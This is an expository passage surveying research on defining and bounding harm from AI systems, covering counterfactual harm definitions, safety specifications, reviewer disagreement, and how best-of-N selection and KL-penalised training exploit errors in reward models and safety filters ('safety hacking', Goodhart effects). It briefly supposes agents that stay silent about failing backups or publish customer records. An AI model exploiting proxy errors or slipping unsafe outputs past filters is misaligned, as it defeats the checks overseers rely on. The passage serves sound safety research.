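Both groups test their definitions on two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

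Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default and find that Treatment 1 harms nobody, since everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have recovered without it.

Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every other option. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but would have been cured by Treatment 2, which is 80% of the 20% who die. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, because it kills them before the disease can.

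They also object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing looks better than Treatment 2. This is true if the doctor considers only harm, but Richens and colleagues recommend maximising expected utility minus λ times harm. Doing nothing then scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so doing nothing scores higher only if λ is above 3. The objection still has some force, because Richens and colleagues use λ values of 10 and 100 in an example about drug doses.

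### When the default decides the verdict

Changing only the default can reverse a verdict. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who can prescribe medication or operate. Medication keeps the patient stable (utility 0.5). Suppose surgery has a 90% chance of a full cure (utility 1) and a 10% chance of death (utility 0).

| Default utility | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery | Less harmful choice |
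|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full health) | 0.45 | 0.05 | Surgery |
| 0.5 (life on medication) | 0 | 0.05 | Medication |

With a default of 1, medication does 0.5 of harm in the 90% of cases where surgery would have cured the patient. Surgery does 0.5 of harm in the 10% of cases where the patient dies, since medication would have kept them at 0.5, so surgery is less harmful on average. The paper uses simple shortfalls from the default, which average 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery, so surgery is less harmful by that measure too. With a default of 0.5, medication never does harm. Surgery becomes the less harmful choice when the default rises above about 0.56.

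The higher default suits a patient who finds anything short of normal health unacceptable, and the lower one suits a patient used to the medication. Somebody has to decide what the patient can reasonably expect before a computer can calculate the harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which gives an earlier yes-or-no version of the definition, also makes the default depend on context.

Richens and colleagues let whoever applies their definition of harm choose the default action. Alice does Bob no harm by not giving him a set of golf clubs if she is a stranger, but she harms him if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them. A coding agent that notices a failing backup and says nothing does no harm if silence is the default, but does harm if its job includes monitoring the backups. The researchers consider this flexibility an advantage because calling an action "harmful",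 like calling a medicine "effective", requires a comparison. That is a good defence of the definition, but it also means the calculation depends on an earlier judgement about what the agent owes people.

People seem to adjust their standards to the context. Beckers and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Rigoli and colleagues, in which people chose differently in low-value and high-value contexts even when the odds and payoffs were the same. A shifting default would explain this, but so would a change in how much people value the same amount of money, which is how Rigoli and colleagues interpret it.

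A harder test compares two stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking $2. In the other, she kills Bob painlessly from a distance because she has no other way to stop someone from torturing him to death. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob only in the first story, yet both stories have the same causal structure and ranking of outcomes. Richens and colleagues get the intuitive answers by counting only the direct effect of Alice's action in the first story and its total effect in the second. They justify using the total effect on the grounds that Alice killed Bob to prevent the torture. Her reason is not in the causal model, so a formula that uses only the model cannot give both answers.

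### What outcome records leave out

Even if everyone agrees on the default, records of outcomes may not show how much harm an action did. A perfect trial of Treatment 2 would show that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% survive with it. The 20% who die after treatment might all have survived without it, or none of them might have, so the trial is consistent with any harm rate from 0% to 20%. The figure of 10% comes from assuming that a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are independent. A cautious designer could use 20%, and Richens and colleagues describe how to find such upper limits when the causal model is unknown.

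They also prove that this problem affects any objective that scores only the context, the action and the outcome. Most rewards in machine learning are of this kind, including those learned from human feedback. An action is *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as high an expected utility and does less harm. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem assumes at least three actions and a person who cares to some degree about outcomes. For example, a designer could add a penalty for deaths after Treatment 2. If a manufacturing error later swapped the effects of the two treatments, the penalty would steer the agent towards the more harmful one.

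Penalising risk does not solve the problem either. In another example from the paper, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. Its penalty counts the market's fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return.

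Richens and colleagues also applied the definition to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to clinical trial data. In this model, with no drug as the default, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. An objective based only on average benefit would miss this trade-off. But the calculation requires a causal model of how each patient would have done without the drug, and such models are much harder to build for a chatbot's advice.

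The shortfall definition is harder to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action did harm probably takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most practical models to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition cannot handle cases like their drug model, where doses and outcomes vary continuously.

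### Adding up harm over chances and people

A measure of harm for one person in one situation must also handle uncertain outcomes, usually by taking the expected harm. Beckers and colleagues show that this can conflict with what people want. Suppose a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A fast, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000. The expected utility is about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, but buyers in the example prefer the faster car even when they know the risks.

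The paper can reproduce this preference by giving a chance of one in two million a weight of zero. But people sometimes overweight small risks. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. A weighting that predicts people's choices may therefore differ from one they would endorse on reflection. Beckers and colleagues suspect that ignoring everyday risks may partly be a real preference, because people value driving as part of normal life. Even so, if a designer gives fatal crashes a weight of zero, the bound on harm leaves out those deaths.

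Combining the judgements of several people raises a similar problem. Suppose three people rate the harm of output X as 0, 0 and 9, and of output Y as 3, 3 and 4. X has the lower mean (3 against about 3.3), but Y has the lower maximum (4 against 9), so which output counts as less harmful depends on the rule used. Calculation cannot show which rule is right, because the choice depends on how much one person's serious objection should count against two people's mild ones.

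Knowing what the ratings represent can help us decide. If all three people are estimating the same quantity and make random errors, the mean is sensible. If the 9 comes from the only pharmacist in the group, the other two may have missed the danger. If each person is instead reporting harm to themselves, the mean lets two people's comfort offset one person's injury. Using the mean also assumes everyone uses the scale the same way. If the third person's ratings understate harm by a quarter relative to the others', multiplying them by 4/3 changes the means to 4 and about 3.8, and Y becomes the better choice.

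Adding up harm instead of utility can avoid some repugnant conclusions. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy man, Billy, and save five patients with his organs. Maximising total utility favours killing him. They conclude that if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody. But if the default for the five patients were survival, sparing Billy would harm all five, while killing him would harm only one person. In their example with two treatments, they do take being cured as the default. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the moral verdict in the organ case depends almost entirely on which default is used.

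The paper also proposes a penalty for policies that concentrate harm on particular groups. Suppose a policy does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, so the average harm is 0.01. If all 1,000 belong to a group of 5,000, the average in that group is 0.2. The policy gets a penalty α if the difference between the two averages, 0.19, exceeds a tolerance β. Somebody must choose α and β and list the protected groups in advance.

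### A proof relative to a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the definition of harm at the centre of a general plan for safe AI, which has three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and can give several probability distributions when the designers are unsure which is right. A *safety specification* describes acceptable effects mathematically by assigning a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. A *verifier* calculates or bounds that value, and the system counts as safe if the value is within a permitted range.

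For example, an AI might propose DNA sequences for a laboratory to make. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could be used to make pathogens, and the verifier checks that each sequence's risk is below a limit. At best, the verifier proves that the system always meets the specification. If it cannot, it may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time increases.

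Engineers can partly account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about 90%. They can also monitor the running system for failed predictions and switch to a backup if they find any. A wrong specification is harder to detect because it causes no failed predictions. A verifier might correctly prove that a chatbot's advice sends fewer than one user in 10,000 to hospital, but the proof would not cover users who become ill from the advice and stay at home.

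This makes the specification the most contestable part. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with harmful advice from a chatbot. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Designers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Harm is also a vague concept with disputed borderline cases, and any simpler proxy for it is subject to Goodhart's law.

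The paper ranks specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want in every context). Human judges' intuitions are at level 1, a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets is at level 2, and handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties are at level 3. An appendix suggests starting from the shortfall definition of harm, but calls using it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

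Dalrymple and colleagues reply that their plan is not unusual, because most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, which people can then judge. They also point out that regulators and the public can inspect a written specification and challenge it. This is an advantage over a learned score, because people can dispute the right default or the right way to average before anyone deploys the system.

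### One sentence with several readings

A designer may not have to choose a single formal definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that labelling enough examples of every safety rule by hand is impractical. They cite Bengio's proposal to train a system that translates ordinary sentences into formal random variables and gives a probability for each possible translation. The system can then reason about harm without relying on one reading.

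Suppose the rule is that the chatbot must not give unacceptable advice. The company might mean advice that is likely to injure the user, advice that a qualified professional would refuse to give, or advice that leaves the user worse off than no advice at all. Suppose these readings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that an answer about sleeping pills has a 0.02, 0.5 and 0.01 chance of breaking the rule under each, respectively. The weighted average chance of a violation is 0.163, and the highest is 0.5. Unlike a single learned score of 0.163, the separate figures show that nearly all of the risk comes from the reading about professionals, so the system can query the company about whether it meant that.

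The proposal works best when someone had a definite rule in mind and worded it badly, and is less convincing when people sincerely mean different things. If pharmacists judge harm by professional standards and patients judge it by whether they are left worse off, neither reading is the true one. The numbers 0.3 and 0.1 are then closer to voting weights than to probabilities, and more labels will shift them towards whichever group supplies the most. The safety proofs of Bengio and colleagues assume that one hypothesis is true, so they do not cover this case.

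Taking the highest risk over all readings avoids choosing weights, but almost any response to a medical question, even a refusal, is unacceptable on some reading. The list may also omit the reading the company intended. Labels cannot distinguish two readings that agree on every labelled case, as with harm and the record of harm. The proposal is still better than hiding the ambiguity inside a classifier, but somebody must decide which readings to include.

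### How much do people agree on harm labels?

These problems would matter less if people nearly always agreed on which outputs are harmful. The usual measure of agreement, the percentage of cases that two people label the same way, can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 30 of 1,000 answers as harmful, but only 10 of those answers are the same. They agree on 960 answers, or 96%, but they would agree on about 94% by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only about 0.31 here.

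The reviewers' disagreement affects what a bound on harm means. If the company builds a filter that perfectly matches the first reviewer's labels, the filter blocks 30 answers and releases 970. None of the released answers is harmful by the first reviewer's standard, but 20 of them, or about 2.1%, are harmful by the second reviewer's standard, compared with 3% without a filter.

Labels from a language model add the model's own errors to this disagreement. The best general-purpose model in the ProbGuard comparison would miss one unsafe text in six if its misses and false alarms were equally common. Even a perfect score would show only that the model reproduces the reference labels. If those labels came from a majority vote among three reviewers, the model would also miss every harm that only one of them noticed.

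### Is a cautious partial specification enough?

A bound on harm requires a measure that is never too low, but the measure need not be exact. Suppose a computable score *g*(*a*) is at least as high as *C*ᵢ(*a*), the harm of output *a* by person *i*'s standard, for every person and every output. If the expected value of *g* is at most 1, expected harm is at most 1 by everybody's standard. The lowest such score is the maximum rating, which was 9 for X and 4 for Y. Disagreement then makes the system less useful, because the system rejects more outputs, but the bound still holds.

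Dalrymple and colleagues make a related case for conservative specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. They also list limited guarantees that would be useful soon, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Engineers can check these properties without a theory of harm. A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For a self-driving car, engineers can write down what counts as safe driving even if they cannot formally define correct object recognition.

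This approach is much less convincing for a general assistant. If one person gives every output the highest rating, *g* becomes useless, and leaving that person out means deciding whose standards count. More importantly, *g* must cover harms that nobody thought to rate. A synthesiser that cannot make the listed pathogens might make an unlisted one, and a coding agent that cannot delete customer records might publish them. A partial specification limits only the harms it covers, so we need a separate argument that the remaining harms are small.

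Others hold that values cannot be reduced to a formula. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" in 2012. The two stories about Alice and Bob support him, as do judgements that some harms are incomparable. Engineers can still rule out specific, widely recognised harms. Bradley recommended replacing harm with better-behaved notions, and a list of forbidden pathogens fits that advice quite well. His criticism is a stronger objection to the idea that one learned score could represent harm in every conversation.

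If investigators keep finding serious harms from outputs that broke none of the rules, and adding rules does not make such cases rarer, people who trust partial specifications should become less confident in them. People who doubt that values can be measured should become less sure of that if a score fixed in advance can predict reviewers' verdicts in unfamiliar situations about as well as the reviewers can reproduce their own verdicts a month later.

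It would also help to give the same facts to reviewers who disagree, let them hear one another's reasons, and ask them to label the cases again. If they then mostly agree, the original labels lacked context, and the company can collect better ones. If they still disagree, more labels will not resolve the disagreement, and someone has to choose whose standard of harm the bound will use.

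## Does a small average error keep harm small once outputs are selected?

Even if reviewers agree on every label, a company needs a model to predict their labels for new outputs, and that model will sometimes be wrong. Engineers usually test it on typical outputs and report its average error. But a system that searches for the highest score favours outputs the model overrates, so the error on the output it returns tends to be larger than the average.

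Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of about 3.5. On average, half of that is error, so its true quality is about 1.8. Selection has improved the answer, but anyone who trusts the score will overrate it by about 1.8, even though the proxy's average error across all answers is zero.

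Limiting how strongly a system selects outputs limits how much selection can magnify the proxy's errors. If the proxy has root-mean-square error ε on outputs from the base distribution, its average error on the output that best-of-*N* returns is at most √*N* × ε, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step that gives the chi-squared bound. If ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for *N* = 100 and 1 for *N* = 10,000. When the proxy estimates harm, the expected true harm of the returned output is at most its average estimated harm plus √*N* × ε.

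Without such a limit, a low average error guarantees little about rare outputs. If the base produces an output once in a million times and ε is 0.01, the proxy can be wrong about that output by as much as 10. Engineers who knew the probability of the base's rarest output could choose an ε low enough to rule this out. But for any ε above zero, some base distribution contains an output so rare that the proxy can be badly wrong about it and still have an average error within ε. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved general versions of both statements for reinforcement learning in 2024, and showed that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from the base.

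### Unsafe answers that pass a filter

Some systems use one learned model to filter out unsafe answers and another to rank the rest. Wachi and colleagues study one such method, constrained best-of-*N*, which draws *N* answers, discards those whose safety score is below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. If no answer remains, it returns nothing. They use the term *safety hacking* for returning an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

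Selection can turn a small average error into large harm only if the filter lets some unsafe answers through (contamination) and the ranking then places them above the safe ones (amplification). For example, a reward model that measures helpfulness might score complete instructions above vague ones, and if the request is dangerous, the complete instructions are more harmful.

For any score *t*, let *s* be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above *t*. Let *u* be the same chance for an unsafe draw. If at least one unsafe draw scores above *t* and no safe draw does, the system returns an unsafe answer. Therefore

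P(unsafe choice) ≥ (1 − *s*)^*N* − (1 − *s* − *u*)^*N*.

If at least one safe draw scores above *t* and no unsafe draw does, the system returns a safe answer. Therefore

P(unsafe choice) ≤ 1 − (1 − *u*)^*N* + (1 − *s* − *u*)^*N*.

Suppose *u* is 1% and *s* is 0.1% at some score *t*. With *N* = 100, the chance of choosing an unsafe output is between about 57% and 96%. Every *t* gives valid bounds, so an analyst can try many scores and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

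Suppose that 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. At the highest score of any safe answer, *s* is zero, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is 63% for *N* = 100 and 99% for *N* = 500. A KL limit would not necessarily prevent this. Best-of-500 has a density ratio of at most 500, so its KL divergence from the base is at most 6.2 nats, which is below both limits that Cohen and colleagues set for their Mixtral-based agent.

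The probability of choosing an unsafe answer can approach 1 as *N* grows, even if some safe answers have very high scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that this happens if a threshold can be chosen for each *N* so that the expected number of safe draws above it (*N* × *s*) approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe draws above it (*N* × *u*) grows without limit. This condition holds, for example, if true rewards stay within a fixed range and the reward model's errors have normal tails in both groups, with a larger standard deviation for unsafe answers.

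They illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the errors in the reward score have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1 for unsafe ones. Among runs that return an answer, the share returning an unsafe one rises from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for both groups, that share falls to zero by 32 draws. A large search is therefore dangerous only if the largest ranking errors favour unsafe answers.

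More accurate models delay the problem but may not remove it. In another example from the paper, a fraction *p* of answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score slightly higher than the safe ones. The root-mean-square errors of both models are proportional to √*p*, so they approach zero as *p* does. But about 4.6/*p* draws are always enough for a 99% chance of choosing an unsafe answer. If *p* is one in 10,000, that is about 46,000 draws. With only 16 draws, the chance is at most 0.16% by the union bound, however the answers are ranked.

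### Tests of filtered best-of-*N*

Wachi and colleagues then tested real language models on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench project determined which answers counted as unsafe. In two further tests, the researchers replaced either the ranking model or the filter.

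| Filter and ranking | Unsafe choices, *N* = 1 | Unsafe choices, *N* = 256 | Part with no safe answer available | Part where an unsafe answer beat a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns split the rate at *N* = 256 between its two possible causes, apart from rounding. With more draws, the system nearly always had a safe answer available, but Beaver often ranked an unsafe one higher. When Skywork ranked the same answers instead, selection made the system safer. In the main test with Beaver, GPT-5 mini also rated the chosen answers for safety and helpfulness together. Its ratings fell as *N* grew, even though Beaver's scores rose.

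These results support the proposed mechanism, but the effect was modest. Selection with Beaver added about 4 percentage points to a rate that was already 9.1% with a single draw, so at this scale the filter's mistakes mattered more than the extra search. A ranking model that always ranked safe answers first would have reduced the rate to 1.6%. The prompts were deliberately adversarial, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Another classifier supplied the labels, so the test would miss any harm that both that classifier and the filter fail to detect.

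### Limiting amplification

A designer can limit amplification without knowing anything about the tails of the reward scores. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the system's choices and a random choice among those answers. Wachi and colleagues apply the chi-squared inequality to the yes-or-no event of an unsafe choice and get

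P(unsafe choice) ≤ κ + √(χ² × κ × (1 − κ)).

With κ = 1% and χ² = 1, the bound on the chance of an unsafe choice is 0.01 + √0.0099, or about 11%. A system reaches this bound exactly if it makes every unsafe answer about 11 times as likely and every safe one slightly less likely. Limiting the density ratio gives a much stronger bound here. If no accepted answer can become more than twice as likely, χ² is still at most 1, but the chance of an unsafe choice is at most 2%.

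The filter's average error limits κ. Suppose the filter accepts scores of at least 0.95, where 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe. Its error on every unsafe answer it accepts is then at least 0.95. If its root-mean-square error is 0.1 and it accepts 83% of all answers, κ is at most 0.1² / (0.95² × 0.83), or about 1.3%. A small average error therefore helps bound harm, as long as there is also a limit on selection.

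Wachi and colleagues propose a method that cuts off extreme reward scores, then chooses randomly among accepted answers, giving more weight to those with higher scores. If the remaining range of scores is *R* and β is the chosen degree of caution, χ² is at most *R*/β, however many answers the method draws. In the simulation, with *R* = 4 and β = 1, the rate of unsafe choices stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%, far below the theoretical limit of about 34%.

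The cautious method cannot correct the filter's errors, and it also weakens a ranking that happens to favour safe answers. With Skywork and 256 draws, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-*N*. A designer with good evidence that a ranking model favours safe answers might reasonably prefer to use it at full strength, but that evidence covers only searches of about the size tested.

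### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Training a model under a KL penalty is another way of selecting outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if the proxy's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an error above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

For example, suppose the chance that the base model's output scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces them once in 1,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves like the base model, adds at least 1 to the average score with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. A policy that scores above a million once in 10,000 outputs adds at least 100 with a divergence of about 0.003 nats. The average score can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. With a light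 tail, where the chance of a score above *t* is *e*^(−*t*), producing scores above 1,000 once in 1,000 outputs would require a divergence of about 1 nat.

If the extreme scores come from errors, the new policy scores hardly better than the base policy on the true objective. The paper's term for this is "catastrophic Goodhart", which somewhat overstates the danger. The theorem shows that a policy with an enormous proxy reward may bring people no benefit, but it does not show that the policy will cause a disaster.

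For a bound on harm, the tail of the harm itself matters more. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity has a light tail under the base model, limiting the KL divergence from that model also limits the quantity's average. For example, if harm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 units, a limit of 2 nats allows expected harm to rise by at most 5 × √(2 × 2) = 10 units. But if harm has a heavy tail, the theorem about reward applies to harm too, and no KL limit above zero bounds expected harm. A limit on the density ratio still bounds it if expected harm under the base model is finite. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns have heavy tails, so a KL limit might not be enough for an agent that trades shares.

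### Do light tails make a proxy safe?

If the error and the true utility are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty increases true utility without limit, as long as utility has no upper bound. This result requires independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy whose error averages zero at every level of true utility but varies only among outputs with a utility between −1 and 1. The error still has light tails, yet nearly all of the highest proxy scores belong to these mediocre outputs, so heavy selection never yields the best ones.

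They also measured the tails of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would overrate. If a policy output the best of these strings 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats and it would gain only about 0.02 units of reward, so a KL penalty would easily discourage this.

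This suggests that heavy tails were not a serious problem for these two models. The evidence is weaker for errors than for scores, because light-tailed scores usually, but not always, have light-tailed errors. Random sampling also gives little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and the targeted search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

Light tails have not prevented over-optimisation in practice. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation using a larger reward model in place of human judges. As a language model moved further from its base, its score from the larger model rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, since outputs that exploit the proxy may have features people dislike. They acknowledge that Gao's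 reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

### Training on the wrong reward

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares two ideal models, one maximising the true ("gold") reward and the other a proxy, with the same KL penalty λ. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's base probability by *e*^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, overestimating an output's reward by 1 unit therefore makes that output 2.7 times more likely when λ is 1, and about 22,000 times more likely when λ is 0.1.

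If both rewards are bounded, the true reward lost by using the proxy is at most

*C* × (standard deviation of the true reward) × ε,

where *C* depends on λ. For a fixed λ, a small enough average error does keep the loss small. This does not contradict the result about heavy tails, because bounded rewards cannot have them. But the example of the overestimated output shows how quickly the effect of an error can grow as the penalty weakens, so a proxy that is accurate enough for cautious training may not be accurate enough for aggressive training.

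Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that when *n* reward models are averaged, the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so 100 models reduce it about tenfold compared with one. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. If all 100 learned from reviewers who overlook the same kind of harm, averaging does not remove the resulting error. The paper leaves such systematic errors to future work, although they are probably the most important kind for bounding harm.

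Its experiments measured how much learned reward different methods gained for a given KL divergence when summarising posts and answering prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. Best-of-*N*, with *N* up to 10,000, came close to the theoretical maximum, while two common training methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. Best-of-*N* is therefore an efficient way to raise a score, but the experiments do not show whether a higher score meant less harm.

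### Pessimism about uncertain scores

The number of draws in best-of-*N* does two jobs. More draws make it likelier that the system finds a good answer, but they also give the proxy more chances to err. Huang and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall against a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

*R* × *C*/*N* + √*N* × ε,

where *R* is the range of rewards and *C* is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient (1 + χ²). The first term falls as *N* grows and the second rises.

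They prove that even with the best choice of *N*, the shortfall can be as large as roughly ε^(2/3). Their pessimistic method, which penalises chi-squared divergence, achieves a shortfall of roughly ε when *C* is small. For ε = 0.001, the shortfall is roughly 0.001 instead of 0.01, but the method needs roughly 1,000 draws instead of 100. Once its degree of caution is fixed, further draws do not weaken the guarantee. However, the ideal degree of caution depends on ε and *C*, and a developer may know neither.

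Best-of-*N* does nearly as well as the pessimistic method if the comparison policy has a small density ratio everywhere, not just on average. But the developer must choose *N* well, and the right *N* can differ between prompts.

*From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes unusual answers using a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the penalty is a multiple of its prediction error. The researchers trained the network on Llama 3.2 3B's answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They then tested the same model on GSM8K, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best *N* and at the largest *N*, 512.

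| Score used for selection | GSM8K: best, last | MATH-500: best, last | BigBench-Hard: best, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On familiar problems, the combined score worked best and largely prevented the decline. On the other two sets, the penalty alone worked better, and on BigBench-Hard the combined score still lost 7.5 points between its best result and *N* = 512. Pessimism therefore reduced the damage from a poor reward model but did not make its scores useful on unfamiliar tasks.

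In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer had ignored the required format, which probably made it look unusual. Familiarity is a reasonable clue to correctness in school mathematics but a weaker clue to safety. If a chatbot often gives the same dangerous advice about sleeping pills, that advice is typical and receives little penalty. The researchers expect the method to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on correctness.

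The penalty is also a proxy, so a larger search might find bad answers that get a high reward and a low penalty. Larger versions of the network predicted the features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

### Which assumptions can a developer check?

A developer who places no limit on selection needs to know that safe outputs keep outnumbering unsafe ones at the highest scores. Real reward models do not reliably meet this condition. When the reward models Beaver and Skywork scored the same accepted answers, unsafe answers had the heavier upper tail under Beaver, while safe answers did under Skywork. Even for Skywork, 256 answers per prompt are too few to show what a search through a million would find.

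A bound that limits the density ratio is easier to check, because the check only requires measuring the rate of harm before selection. If experts label 3,000 randomly chosen answers that passed the filter and find none unsafe, the true share of unsafe answers is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A system that makes no accepted answer more than 10 times as likely as it was before selection then chooses an unsafe one at most 1% of the time, however badly it ranks the answers. But on the adversarial prompts in the tests with Llama Guard, about 9% of accepted answers were already unsafe. The same limit then gives a nearly useless bound of 91%, so the developer would need a better filter first.

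These calculations cover answers that a system draws independently. An agent that rewrites an answer several times to raise its score is harder to analyse, because each attempt depends on the scores of earlier ones, and the agent may end up with an answer the base model would almost never produce. Wachi and colleagues suggest that this kind of search could amplify a filter's mistakes more than independent draws do, but they have not measured the effect.

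## Can bounds cover rare, irreversible and accumulating harm?

Limiting selection can keep the chance of an unsafe answer at 1%, but a popular chatbot gives millions of answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, something a model does once in a million answers happens about 2,500 times a day. People can correct most bad answers, but they cannot recover a deleted archive that had no backup. For irreversible harm like this, the relevant risk is the chance that it ever happens across all answers.

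### How small risks add up

In the exploding bandit, a 10% risk at each of 25 steps added up to a 93% chance of an explosion. That figure, 1 − 0.9²⁵, assumes that the risk stays the same whatever happened at earlier steps. If the steps affect one another, the union bound still holds:

P(at least one harm) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ,

where *p*ₜ is the chance of harm at step *t*. For 25 steps at 10% the sum is 2.5, which is useless as a limit on a probability, but for small risks the bound can be nearly exact. If an agent will take a million actions and its operator accepts a 1% chance of disaster overall, each action may carry a risk of at most one in 100 million. Knowing that the actions were independent would raise this limit by only about 0.5%.

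Dependence between failures can make losses rarer but larger, even when the expected number of losses stays the same. Imagine 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of wiping its customer's data. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one loss is 63%. If a shared flaw makes all the copies fail together, the chance of any loss is only 0.1%, but every customer loses data at once. The expected number of losses is 1 in both cases.

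A guardrail's own chance of being wrong also counts towards the total. The plausible-set bound of Bengio and colleagues holds at all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If the guardrail blocks every action whose bound exceeds ε, the chance of any harm in *n* actions is at most

δ + *n* × ε.

The first term, δ, does not grow with the number of actions, which is a strength of the method. But with δ = 5%, the guaranteed total cannot fall below 5%, however small ε is. To guarantee a total of at most 1% over a million actions, a designer could choose δ = 0.5% and ε = one in 200 million. The smaller δ would make the guardrail keep more hypotheses and block more harmless actions.

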